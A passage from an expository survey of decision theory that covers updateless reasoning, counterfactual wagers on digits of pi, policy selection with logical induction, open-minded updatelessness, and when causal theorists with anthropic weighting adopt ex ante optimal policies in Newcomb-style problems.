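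A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a later post about the same wager, argued that the problem is not well defined if the agent checks the digit. If the digit is odd, checking would show that it is odd, so there is no fact about what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. If the agent merely takes Omega's word, there is a fact about what it would have done, since Omega can tell a copy of the agent that the digit is even and watch what the copy does.

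The edit also gives the agent a more ordinary reason to pay, similar to the simulated agent's reason for taking Left in *Bomb*. If the agent's calculation returns "even", the digit may be even, or it may be odd and the agent may be the edited copy. An agent that cares about the money its original receives can therefore pay without supposing that pi could have been different.

### The program's author and the program

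*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for paying by imagining an AI that cannot calculate the millionth digit of pi but writes a program that can. The program will face Omega's wager, and the AI will receive whatever the program wins. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked. This amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Anyone willing to bet on unknown digits at all should accept. The program must then pay even when the digit's parity is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

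*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a conflict. An agent that finds the digit obvious should apparently refuse to pay, but a weaker agent asked to design it would want it to pay. The post suggests that the stronger agent should inherit a "logical prior" from its creators, who could not calculate the digit. It should pay Omega in the counterfactual wager but still calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet. The agent therefore has to use the digit for some decisions and disregard it for others.

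As with the coin, this argument gives clearer support for building an agent that pays than for paying. It also makes the right act depend on the builder's computer, since a designer who could have calculated the digit would have built an agent that refuses, while a designer with a slower machine would have built an agent that pays. Everyone can be equally ignorant of a coin toss before it happens, but ignorance of a digit lasts only until someone calculates it. The digit was also fixed all along, so someone who gives no weight to impossible situations can accept that the slower designer chose well and still refuse to pay.

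### A calculator that shows "even"

Another of Nesov's cases concerns evidence about a mathematical fact rather than proof of it. A test asks whether a complicated formula, Q, has an even or odd value, and a correct answer scores 100. The agent has no idea, so it uses a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator shows "even", and the agent writes "even" on its sheet. Omega then asks what the agent would like written on the sheet in the situation where the calculator showed "odd". Q has the same value there, and only the display differs.

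After seeing "even", the agent is 99% sure that Q is even. If Q is even here, it is also even in the other situation, where the calculator must have malfunctioned. So it seems obvious that the other sheet should also say "even".

Nesov's updateless calculation gives the opposite answer. Under the prior, the probability that Q is even and the display is correct is 0.495, and so is the probability that Q is odd and the display is correct. If each sheet follows its own display, the expected score is 0.495 × 100 + 0.495 × 100 = 99. If both sheets are marked "even", it is 50, because Q is even half of the time. Changing the other sheet to "even" gains half a point on average from cases where Q is even and the display is wrong, but loses 49.5 points from cases where Q is odd and the display is correct.

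A commenter objected that the two options were equally good. There is a 99% chance that Q is even, in which case the agent's choice affects the 1% of situations with an odd display. There is a 1% chance that Q is odd, in which case the choice affects the 99% of situations with an odd display. Since 0.99 × 0.01 equals 0.01 × 0.99, neither answer is better. Nesov replied that the 99% came from having seen "even", so it should not be used in a calculation from the prior. The commenter answered that the 99% did not come from that observation, because Omega might have visited the situation with either display, and whichever it visited, the display there would be right 99% of the time.

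They were evaluating different policies.

| Basis of the calculation | Other sheet copies the display seen here | Other sheet keeps its own display |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after seeing "even" | 99% likely to be right | 1% likely to be right |
| Prior, if Omega always consults the agent that sees "even" | 50 | 99 |
| Prior, if Omega picks which agent to consult by the calculator's own odds | 99 | 99 |

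In the bottom row, the agent's policy is to copy whatever it sees, so both sheets are right whenever the consulted agent's calculator is right. Nesov held that, in the problem as stated, Omega arrives only where the display is "even", which gives the middle row.

The commenter's general point was still sound, as an example with an urn shows. The urn is equally likely to hold 90% red and 10% blue balls or the reverse. An agent has drawn a red ball and put it back, and will now win 1 if the next ball is also red and lose 2 if it is blue. If the agent takes the red draw as given but keeps its prior odds on the urn's contents, it values the bet at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. The correct value, after updating on the red draw, is 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 2 = 0.46. An updateless agent avoids this error by evaluating the policy "bet on whichever colour I drew", which is also worth 0.46 by the prior. To do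 this, it must treat the colour it saw as an input to the policy, not as a fixed part of the problem.

Writing "even" on both sheets is still appealing. If half of 200 formulas are even, the calculator shows "even" for 100, and 99 of those are even. An agent that answers "even" each of these times is right about Q 99 times in 100. But if its advice also governs the sheets where the display is "odd", it governs 100 more, and 99 of them should say "odd". The updating agent considers only this formula and the counterpart situation where the calculator malfunctions, while the updateless agent considers everything the same advice would have changed. With a coin, one could say that the toss has its own result in the other history. Here Q is the same in both situations, so it is harder to explain why evidence about Q from one should not count in the other.

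### Paperclips for staples

Wei Dai proposed a version with higher stakes and two agents, one that cares only about the number of paperclips and one that cares only about the number of staples. Omega used the parity of the millionth digit of pi to decide which of them controls the universe. Whoever is in control can make 10¹⁰ of its own product or 10²⁰ of the other's. The paperclip maker wakes up in control and checks the digit. The staple maker then asks for control, arguing that both would have agreed to such an exchange before either knew the digit.

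| What both agents do when in control | Digit favours the paperclip maker | Digit favours the staple maker | Paperclips expected by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep control | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10¹⁰ staples | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Hand it over | 10²⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

According to the prior, the exchange is ten billion times better for each of them. But the paperclip maker now gives up everything it values in return for paperclips in a situation that could not have existed.

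One commenter defended keeping control, arguing that agents coordinating on a joint policy need to set aside only what they don't all know. After a coin toss, the agents on heads and tails know different things, so they have to reason from the odds. Both makers can calculate the same digit, so they may use it, and once they do, the staple maker has nothing to offer. But if Omega had explained the arrangement before the paperclip maker could calculate the digit, and had let it replace itself with a successor, the paperclip maker would have chosen one that hands over control. The commenter then noticed that learning the digit seems to make both agents worse off whatever it is, and conceded that he no longer knew which decision was right.

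Others looked for a reason that did not involve impossible situations. If Omega plays such games across a large universe, then in about half of them a paperclip maker faces a staple maker that has control. If the paperclip maker hands over control here, it may have reason to expect similar agents elsewhere to do the same, which would produce real paperclips. The exchange would then be a sensible trade with agents in other games, but this reasoning does not apply to the single game that Dai described. One commenter suggested addressing this by replacing paperclips with pieces of paper stating that the millionth digit is odd, so that the agent's goal and the digit could not vary independently.

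### Choosing a policy after a little thought

These cases all need a prior over mathematical facts, and it is hard to say when an agent should settle on that prior. An agent that has calculated nothing also has poor beliefs about everything else, including what its policies would do. By the time its beliefs are good, it may already have calculated the digit.

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposed choosing a policy at an intermediate point. The proposal uses logical induction, which runs a simulated market where programs trade bets on mathematical statements. The prices serve as probabilities and improve as the market runs. An agent that can run the market for n steps before it acts chooses a policy earlier, using the prices after f(n) steps. The policy is a program that takes the state of the market after all n steps and returns an act. If f(n) is the base-ten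 logarithm of n, an agent with a million steps available chooses its policy after six.

Such an agent pays in the wager on pi if the digit is too hard to calculate in f(n) steps. The early market prices odd and even about equally, so paying looks better, and the agent can then choose a policy of paying regardless of what the later market shows. It can still use later results for everything else. The agent also does well in the version of Newcomb's problem where it can work out the prediction before choosing. If it selects its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce the selection, it takes one box.

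The agent's behaviour depends largely on the function f, which the theory does not determine. If f grows more slowly, the agent pays in wagers on easier facts, but it also takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies. Demski called the method "just a dirty trick" because it depends on the agent's beliefs becoming sensible before the critical information arrives. Stuart Armstrong asked in a comment whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide at once how to treat them. Demski answered that its initial beliefs would be too poor to recognise one.

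Demski thought one problem would remain for any choice of f. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put, but a troll destroys the bridge, leaving 0, whenever the agent is choosing at random in order to learn. If the agent could prove that crossing yields 0, it would cross only at random, so the troll would destroy the bridge and crossing would yield 0. Because a proof of the claim would make it true, the agent can prove it by Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs. The agent then never deliberately crosses. A slow f only delays the discovery. Paul Christiano doubted this argument in a comment, and Demski agreed that it needed a more thorough check.

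In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski later argued that UDT lacks the concepts needed for coordination among several agents. He had hoped that an agent could choose a policy that gives others a reason to cooperate, or could treat its own cooperation as evidence that similar agents would cooperate too. He now thought that neither idea would work without some further advance, and he connected this failure with UDT's difficulties over mathematical uncertainty. According to *CDT=EDT=UDT*, these difficulties arise because UDT needs a fixed prior, whereas logical induction describes how beliefs should change as one thinks. Demski had spent much effort trying to turn those changing beliefs into something fixed, but he came to think that approach was probably doomed. He proposed asking instead how an agent could learn to behave updatelessly.

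Richard Ngo later suggested adding another stage, in which an even earlier market decides how to use the market that chooses the policy. Martín Soto replied that more stages don't remove the trade-off. They better protect the agent from information it should ignore, but they also give more influence to an early self that knows very little.

### What an agent gives up by not learning

Soto developed this argument in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), responding to the hope that very capable AI systems would avoid conflict with each other simply by being updateless. Knowing a digit of pi, or any other fact, can help an agent in many situations that it can't foresee. But letting its actions depend on the fact can stop it from cooperating with the version of itself that would have existed had the fact been different. An agent can't avoid choosing between using a fact and ignoring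 it by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on all the information, the agent has already updated. Otherwise, it has decided from its prior.

The game of Chicken shows why this matters outside Omega's wagers. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and swerves if necessary, never crashes, but an opponent who knows this will drive straight. Committing early to driving straight avoids that weakness. Even thinking carefully about the opponent first may be a mistake, if it reveals that the opponent is committed too. Two agents that each expect the other to be timid will therefore commit at once and crash, even though each has maximised expected utility by its own prior.

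Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that the agent can learn freely, and restated the problem as deciding which acts should depend on what it learns. The agent has to decide this from its prior, and agents with different priors may decide differently and clash. An updateless policy may still be best by the agent's own prior, but Soto denied that this is enough to make agents do well together.

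A commenter proposed that an agent should update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent pays Omega after a coin toss but refuses to pay after calculating a digit, and it never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The commenter accepted that it would lose money if wagers on digits were common. Soto questioned whether calculation and observation can be separated cleanly, and added that other agents might still exploit an agent that reasons this way. The proposal nevertheless matches many people's reactions to the two wagers.

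### Observations that no one planned for

UDT1.01, a theory by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, instead distinguishes plannable observations from unplanned ones. An agent can write down in advance how it will respond to a plannable observation, such as the forecast in the umbrella example. But to choose among the four umbrella policies, the commuter had to calculate that following the forecast was worth 7.8. That result was an unplanned observation, because it influenced her choice just as the forecast did, but her table had no entry for what to do if it came out differently. She could add entries for every possible result of her calculations, but filling them in would require further calculations, and she would have no plan for their results.

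An agent that commits to a complete table at the start therefore has to rely on what it knew then. Waiting has value because a later choice can use more information, as the commuter's does once she has heard the forecast. Her earlier self should want to bind her later choice only when it expects waiting to do harm.

UDT1.01 assigns different judgements to different versions of the agent:

- It judges the effects of an act on the agent's future by its present beliefs.
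- Where the act affects whether the agent reaches its situation at all, as with Parfit's hitchhiker, it uses the beliefs of the earlier self whose prospects were at stake.
- Where the act affects other branches, as in counterfactual mugging, it uses the beliefs of the latest self that did not yet know which branch it was in.

Another term corrects for mistakes that an earlier self expected a later self to make, such as forgetting that an early commitment can influence people in ways a later decision cannot.

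On this scheme, an agent facing the wager on pi would consult an earlier self that really existed and had not yet calculated the digit. It would not ask what it would believe if the digit were odd, a question Diffractor thinks may have no answer. The direct effects of an act can outweigh the earlier self's promise if they turn out to be far larger than that self imagined.

Diffractor proved a limited guarantee for UDT1.01. By the agent's own estimates, mixing a little of UDT1.01 into any way of responding to a plannable observation helps at least as much as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. The proof needs strong assumptions, and Diffractor could not simply plug a logical inductor into the theory. UDT1.01 therefore offers a promising way to divide authority between earlier and later selves, but it does not yet fully work out how to handle an agent that is unsure about digits of pi.

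### Which prior deserves loyalty

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), also by Demski, tests the reliance on the prior by repeating the wager. Omega asks for another $100 every week, based on the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week to an agent that pays. Judged by the prior, each payment is as good as the one before, so an agent using UDT pays forever. Demski expects readers to become uneasy as the weeks go by, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

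He also imagines an agent whose prior gave it an even chance of being born in Lizard World, where the inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to update. Like No-mega, the predictor that rewards people who would refuse Omega, the lizards can make refusing the better policy as judged by the prior, even for an agent that can see there are no lizards. Stipulating a prior without lizards does not help an agent that has to learn what kind of world it is in, because it needs a broad prior that includes many strange worlds. If the agent is updateless, those worlds may influence its choices indefinitely.

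One remedy is for the agent to use its evidence after a delay. Under Demski's "eventual learning" condition, the agent acts at time t on a prior updated with everything it knew at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps advancing. Suppose that in week t it uses what it knew in week t/10, rounded down. If it learns in week 1 that the coin landed tails, it pays for nine weeks and refuses from week 10 onwards. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent would pay every time, because it would not yet have updated on the latest toss. Demski offers the condition as an illustration and does not insist on it as a rule of rationality.

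Demski's essay includes an imaginary opponent who replies that a UDT agent gives up gains in the actual world only when it has a good reason, and that an agent has to trust its own prior. Demski answers that a reason based on the prior need not be a good one. Suppose we could give an AI the correct human values but had narrowed the correct prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. We would want the AI to find out which was correct and then use it, not keep weighting both equally. Demski thinks people are in the same position with regard to themselves. This is a persuasive reason to revise a prior, but it requires a standard for what makes a prior correct, and he has only sketched one.

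*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes a narrower case, in which an agent thinks of a possibility it had overlooked. Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who foresees her policy and then moves first. She gets 0 if he swerves and she drives straight, −1 if he drives straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She plans to drive straight whatever he does, expecting him to foresee this and swerve. He drives straight, and it then occurs to her that some predictors are crazy and drive straight against anyone.

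An open-minded Alice asks what probability, p, she should have given to a crazy predictor at the outset, and chooses the best policy under that revised prior. Driving straight is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves if p is above one in ten. If she settles on one half, she swerves because −1 is better than −5. If she settles on one in twenty, she drives straight, even though she can see that the other car has not swerved. Revising the prior therefore differs from ordinary updating, since an updating agent would swerve in both cases.

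A sane predictor can exploit this by driving straight if he foresees that doing so will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve. Macé and colleagues describe a second version of the theory, in which she ignores the new possibility whenever considering it would let a predictor exploit her this way. In that version, she crashes into predictors who really are crazy. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version because it follows the best policy by the prior she now endorses, and they show that no version can always both follow that policy and avoid exploitation. Their theory doesn't settle the wager on pi. Calculating a digit rules out a possibility that the agent already had in mind, and they leave mathematical uncertainty for later work.

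The forum's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, now uses that name for any theory that lets some probabilities change without fully updating on evidence. The latest proposal it lists is Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025), which replaces the weighted average over a prior with bargaining. Demski divides the prior into hypotheses and gives each one a fallback, the value it would have if the agent simply updated. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over their fallbacks. The policy cannot leave one hypothesis worse off than its fallback to benefit another, which limits how much the agent can sacrifice for Lizard World.

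Whether this agent accepts Omega's wager depends on how its prior is divided into hypotheses. If a single hypothesis covers both results of a fair coin, paying gains $4,950 on average under that hypothesis, so the agent pays. If "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" are separate hypotheses, paying would lose $100 and return nothing under the even one, so the agent refuses. By the same reasoning, the paperclip maker keeps control of the universe. In the symmetric version of the game, with a digit in place of the coin, a policy of always paying would produce a gain under both hypotheses, so the agent would pay.

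This fits the common feeling that coins and digits differ, but it replaces the problem of choosing a prior with the problem of dividing one. A commenter pointed out another weakness of bargaining. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite interests, anything that benefits one harms the other, and the pair can block a deal that would have benefited all the rest.

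## When an updating agent ends up with the best policy

An absent-minded driver who updates, uses thirder weighting and follows CDT has no reason to depart from the plan he made in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that the same holds in every decision problem with imperfect recall, including problems with predictors that make their forecasts by running copies of the agent. If the agent expects to follow an ex ante optimal policy, no observation gives it a reason to deviate. It can therefore pay Omega while still following CDT and updating. But an agent that reasons this way can also get stuck in a policy that no planner would choose.

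### What a small change in policy is worth

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) applied the result to problems with predictors, using SIA as another name for thirder weighting. A memoryless Cartesian environment is a world that passes through a series of states and ends in one that has a utility. In each state before the last, the agent receives an observation and acts, and the state and the act together determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent remembers nothing from earlier states, so its policy can depend only on its current observation.

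Such a world represents a predictor as a state in which a copy of the agent makes a choice. In counterfactual mugging, suppose that on heads Omega runs a copy, tells it that the coin landed tails and asks it for $100. On tails, the real agent hears the same words. Each of these states occurs in half of all histories, so an agent that hears the request and uses thirder weighting assigns probability 0.5 to being the copy. If it is the copy, paying earns the real agent $10,000. If it is the real agent, paying loses $100. Under CDT, paying is therefore worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as under the prior. The agent has updated on everything it heard, but hearing "tails" no longer rules out heads, because the copy hears it when the coin lands heads.

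The same approach works for the transparent boxes, where a perfect predictor seemed to make it impossible to see the million and take both boxes. Suppose the predictor first shows two full boxes to a copy of the agent. If the agent plans to take both, the real agent will find the million-dollar box empty, so an agent that sees it full knows it is the copy. It would then abandon its plan and leave the $1,000 to win the million for the real agent. If the agent instead plans to leave the $1,000, it sees two full boxes and gives itself an even chance of being the copy. Taking both would cost the real agent $999,000 if the agent choosing is the copy and gain only $1,000 if it is not, so the agent keeps to its plan.

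The proof considers what happens when an agent changes its policy slightly. Suppose it does a on observation o at least some of the time, and now shifts a small probability ε from a to another act, b. Write N(s) for the number of times the agent expects to pass through state s, and Q(s, a) for the expected utility of doing a there once and following the old policy afterwards. The chance of two switches in one history is of the order of ε², which is negligible if ε is small enough. By the prior, the value of the policy then changes by almost exactly

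ε × Σₛ N(s) × [Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

where the sum covers the states in which the agent observes o. Thirder weighting gives each of these states a probability of N(s)/N(o), where N(o) is the number of times the agent expects to observe o. The change is therefore also equal to

ε × N(o) × [CDT value of b − CDT value of a]

If a policy chooses a after observation o but the agent would then prefer b, switching to b in that case alone would raise the policy's expected value under the prior, so the original policy was not ex ante optimal.

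Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) state the link as an equation in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. The rate at which a policy's prior value rises with the probability of an act equals the expected number of visits times the act's CDT value. This is why, on the original highway, the driver's incentive to depart from a rule disappeared exactly where the plan's value peaked.

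The theorem does not constrain the agent's response to observations that never occur under its policy, because N(o) is zero for those observations. Taylor left open how to extend the theorem to problems where uncertainty about mathematics matters, such as those where the agent can simulate its predictor.

### Stable policies that are worse

Dai tested the converse on a driver who gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both. He should never leave. But if he plans to leave at every exit, he knows that any exit he reaches is the first. If he continued, he would leave at the second exit and get 0, so he leaves now and gets 1. Dai found this reasoning crazy, but it follows from CDT with thirder weighting.

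If this driver continues with probability p, his policy has an expected value of 1 − p + 2p² under the prior. The slope is 4p − 1, which is negative below p = 1/4 and positive above it, so always leaving and never leaving are both stable. Continuing with probability 1/4 is also stable, because the slope there is zero, but it is the worst policy, with a value of 0.875.

EDT with halfer weighting avoids this problem. In a comment under Taylor's post, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld showed that this combination also accepts every ex ante optimal policy. Suppose a history contains observation o three times. A halfer divides the history's probability equally among the three occasions. Under EDT, she assumes she makes the same choice on all three, so she counts the history's full utility on each occasion. The three shares of probability, each multiplied by that utility, add up to the history's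 original probability times its utility.

The halfer also discards histories in which o never occurs, but her response to o can't affect whether she observes it, because she can respond only after observing it. Her ranking of acts therefore matches the ranking by prior expected value, provided her choices on all other observations stay fixed. She accepts a policy if no change in her response to a single observation, however large, would raise its prior expected value. CDT with thirder weighting rules out a policy only if a small change would raise that value roughly in proportion to the size of the change. Dai's driver has only one possible observation, so as a halfer she accepts only the policy of never leaving.

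Dai pointed out that dividing each history's probability and adding the shares back up has no effect, and he called discarding histories "at best useless busywork". Oesterheld agreed that the division makes no mathematical difference. He had included it because philosophers usually assume that an EDT agent has beliefs about its own position. Such an agent is almost a planner, because although it updates, the update for a single observation divides everything by the same number.

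Oesterheld's result requires the agent to treat its choices on other observations as fixed. If the agent takes its choice in a white room as evidence about its choice in a black one, it can reject the best policy, as Conitzer's sure loss shows.

Tewolde and colleagues call a policy a CDT equilibrium if a thirder who follows CDT would keep to it, and an EDT equilibrium if a halfer who follows EDT would. They restate Oesterheld and Conitzer's result that every ex ante optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. Neither statement holds in reverse. In their example, the agent chooses L, C or R in a situation it may meet twice, and X or Y in another situation. Its expected payoff is 5 × P(L) × P(R) × P(X) + P(R) × P(Y).

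| Policy | Value by the prior | CDT equilibrium | EDT equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, and X | 0 | Yes | No |
| R, and Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| L or R with equal chances, and X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

With the policy in the top row, the agent would need to choose L once and R once to earn anything, so changing a single choice achieves nothing. An EDT agent can consider randomising between L and R on both occasions, and prefers to. The policy in the middle row can be improved only by changing what the agent does in both situations at once, which neither agent considers.

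An equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a game much like the one with prizes of $10 and $20, in which an agent goes left or right twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. Two lefts earn 1, two rights earn 2 and one of each earns nothing. Going left twice is an equilibrium under both CDT and EDT, and would remain one if two rights earned a million. The two theories agree here because the agent makes each of its two decisions only once, and they differ only in problems with absentmindedness.

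Demski summarised these results by equating CDT with thirder weighting, EDT with halfer weighting and UDT1.0. Dai corrected him, because the three differ in how well they coordinate an agent's choices. CDT with thirder weighting can fail to coordinate even choices that follow the same observation, as his driver example shows. EDT with halfer weighting coordinates those but not choices that follow different observations. UDT1.0 can probably coordinate some of these too, if the agent's output on one observation is evidence about its output on another, but others seem to need UDT1.1.

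### A predictor who is right three times in four

Many predictors are wrong too often to be running a perfect copy of the agent. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* whether one can still describe such predictors as running copies. In one of their examples, the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 75% of the time, so taking only the opaque box is worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000.

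To model this predictor, they suppose she tosses a fair coin. On heads, she fills the opaque box at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes one box. So she fills it for 75% of agents who take one box and 25% of those who take both, as required. An agent facing the boxes might be in any of three situations, and thirder weighting makes them equally likely.

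| The agent's situation | Probability | Effect of taking one box instead of two |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and the coin landed heads | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Real, and the coin landed tails | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Simulated, and the coin landed tails | 1/3 | +$1,000,000 |

Under CDT, the agent takes one box because doing so is better by about $332,667. The agent makes an average of 1.5 choices per game, and 1.5 times this gain is $499,000, the difference between $750,000 and $251,000.

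A halfer who follows CDT also takes one box here, though she gives herself only a 1/4 chance of being simulated. She goes wrong when the predictor is barely better than chance. Judged by the prior, taking one box is better if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. In the same model, a thirder starts taking one box at exactly that accuracy, but a halfer takes both boxes until the accuracy reaches about 50.1%.

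### Forecasts that vary smoothly with the policy

A forecast can also depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. The main example from Cooper and colleagues is a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora decides twice, and a drug stops her remembering the first decision when she makes the second. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

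This formula would be exactly right if Theodora made each decision by running three copies of Dorothea, following the majority five times in six and doing the opposite one time in six. Dorothea could then be herself or any of six copies, so thirder weighting gives her one chance in seven of being herself. Her best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which is worth about 2.19 by the prior and is stable under CDT. Always defecting, worth 2.08, is also stable, and so is cooperating about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy at 1.68.

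The method works whenever a fixed number of copies can reproduce the forecast. Cooper and colleagues show that this is possible only if the forecast's probabilities can be written as polynomials, with no negative coefficients, in the probabilities of the agent's acts. Some smooth curves fail this condition. Suppose a predictor always fills a box for an agent that randomises evenly between two acts, but never for an agent that always does the same thing. If she relied on copies, the randomising agent's copies would sometimes all choose the same act, and she could not then distinguish it from an agent that always chose that act.

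In a second version of the twins' story, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). No fixed number of copies can produce a square root exactly. Theodora can instead run more and more copies, estimate p from their choices and apply the formula to her estimate. As the number of copies grows, the best policies in these approximate problems approach the best policy in the original problem. This works for any forecast that doesn't jump as the policy changes.

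In the other solution, the agent needs an accurate model only near the policy it expects to follow, because stability under CDT depends only on small changes in policy. Cooper and colleagues turn this into a rule for beliefs that does not mention simulations. The agent weights each part of the world that depends on its policy by how strongly that part responds to a small change in the policy. This requires the forecast to have a well-defined slope everywhere, not just to be free of jumps.

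In the second version, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random one time in five. The rule can give her a 1/6 chance of being herself and a 5/6 chance of being Theodora on one of her two occasions. Cooperating loses her 2 if she is herself and gains her 0.6 on average if she is Theodora, so her expected gain is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6. She therefore always cooperates, which is also the best policy judged by the prior.

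### Poisoned wine

Neither solution works if the forecast can jump. In another case from Cooper and colleagues, a predictor leaves the agent a bottle of wine, which she poisons if there is any chance, however small, that the agent would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100 and leaving the bottle alone 0. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is good. If the agent is the real one, drinking gains 1. If it is part of the predictor's forecast, its choice makes no difference, since it expects the real agent not to drink. Under CDT, it therefore wants to drink.

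They prove that CDT fails here under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. The agent must assign some probability to being each exact copy of itself that exists, and none to situations that cannot arise under its policy.

A predictor who relied on copies would not cause this problem. If she ran 1,000 copies and poisoned the wine when any of them drank, the best policy would be to drink about once in 200,000 times, and a CDT agent would accept it. The predictor in the story detects even that chance, so she would always poison the wine of an agent with this policy.

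The positive results also require copies that randomise independently of one another. They use an evidential standard for policies, which is how well the agent can expect to do given that it has a certain policy. If a predictor uses the agent's DNA to make a forecast at birth, a causal theorist who plans at any later time will still plan to take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues show how such a theorist could come to take one box, but only if she thinks she might be part of the forecast.

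### Reasons to think one is a simulation

The obvious objection is that most agents have no reason to think they might be copies run by a predictor. An agent should take that possibility seriously if the predictor runs copies that see what the agent sees. But a predictor who relies on a questionnaire creates no such copies.

The probabilities in these models are also partly arbitrary. The 75% predictor could simulate the agent every time and ignore the result half the time. She would be just as accurate, but the agent would have a 1/2 chance of being simulated instead of 1/3. It would still take one box, with an expected gain of $249,500 on each of two choices, again totaling $499,000. Cooper and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable policies never depends on such details. This makes the advice more robust, but it suggests that the probabilities are a calculating device when no simulation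 exists, since no fact then determines which probability is correct.

They tentatively suggest that an agent could identify with anything it expects to act exactly as it does, even something that isn't a simulation. This idea has some appeal for a nearly perfect forecast but is harder to accept for one that merely correlates with the agent's choice.

Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. A realistic predictor would sort people into categories and predict that each person will do what most people in their category have done before. His example is a town where some families came from Norway and others from Italy. The predictor might look at church membership, library loans or bowling scores, and be right 80% of the time. A resident who reaches for both boxes should then expect the opaque one to be empty, because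 something in her background, perhaps a book that many of her neighbours have also read, influences both her choice and theirs. Taking both boxes still gets her $1,000 more, so Neal thinks she should take both.

He supports this with a simpler case in which the predictor treats everyone alike. She puts $1,000,000 in every opaque box if most people would take one box, and leaves them all empty if most would take both. People who think they are typical still take their own choice as evidence about the majority. But whatever the majority does, anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than anyone who takes one.

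If an 80% predictor works the way Cooper and her co-authors describe the 75% predictor, the resident has a three in eight chance of being a simulation. But if the predictor has only a list of library loans, the resident can't be a simulation, and believing otherwise can't justify taking one box. By the prior, taking one box still has the higher expected value conditional on the choice, $800,000 against $201,000 for taking both. In this kind of case, a causal theorist who knows how the predictor works can therefore reject the best policy as Cooper and her co-authors define it.

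Neal reaches the opposite conclusion when the predictor is almost always right. He argues that predicting human choices with an accuracy like 99.99% would require a detailed simulation of a person's thoughts, since a choice may depend on which memory comes to mind or whether a pencil breaks. He assumes that consciousness depends on how a system functions, so the simulation would be conscious and could not tell that it was not the real person. Anyone facing the boxes should then assign a probability of one half to being the simulation. Under CDT, taking one box gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT agrees with EDT. If Neal is right, people in the most familiar version of Newcomb's problem have reason to suspect that they are simulations.

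Someone could reply that a simulation would have no experiences, so the person choosing would know that she is real because she knows that she has experiences. Neal accepts that on this view she should treat the forecast like any other statistical prediction and take both boxes. Others may feel that uncertainty about being real changes the problem, because she is no longer sure that the boxes are already full or empty. Neal allows for this too, but thinks that Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor would then be impossible.

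As in *Bomb*, the argument also assumes that a simulation would care about its real counterpart. Without that concern, someone who follows CDT takes both boxes. Neal finds it bizarre that a simulation would be indifferent to the real person when their thoughts are nearly identical and the simulation can never be sure it isn't that person. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care about her own future. This is a good argument against complete indifference, but a person could still care more about herself than about a near-duplicate. With these payoffs, even slight concern for the duplicate is enough to make her take only one box, because the million is a thousand times larger than the sum she gives up.

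### Three simulations

Neal also considers a predictor who runs three simulations and goes by the majority. Suppose the real person and all three simulations take one box with probability p. Each of them has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case taking one box loses $1,000. Each has a 3/4 chance of being simulated, and a simulated choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from taking one box is therefore

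−¼ × $1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

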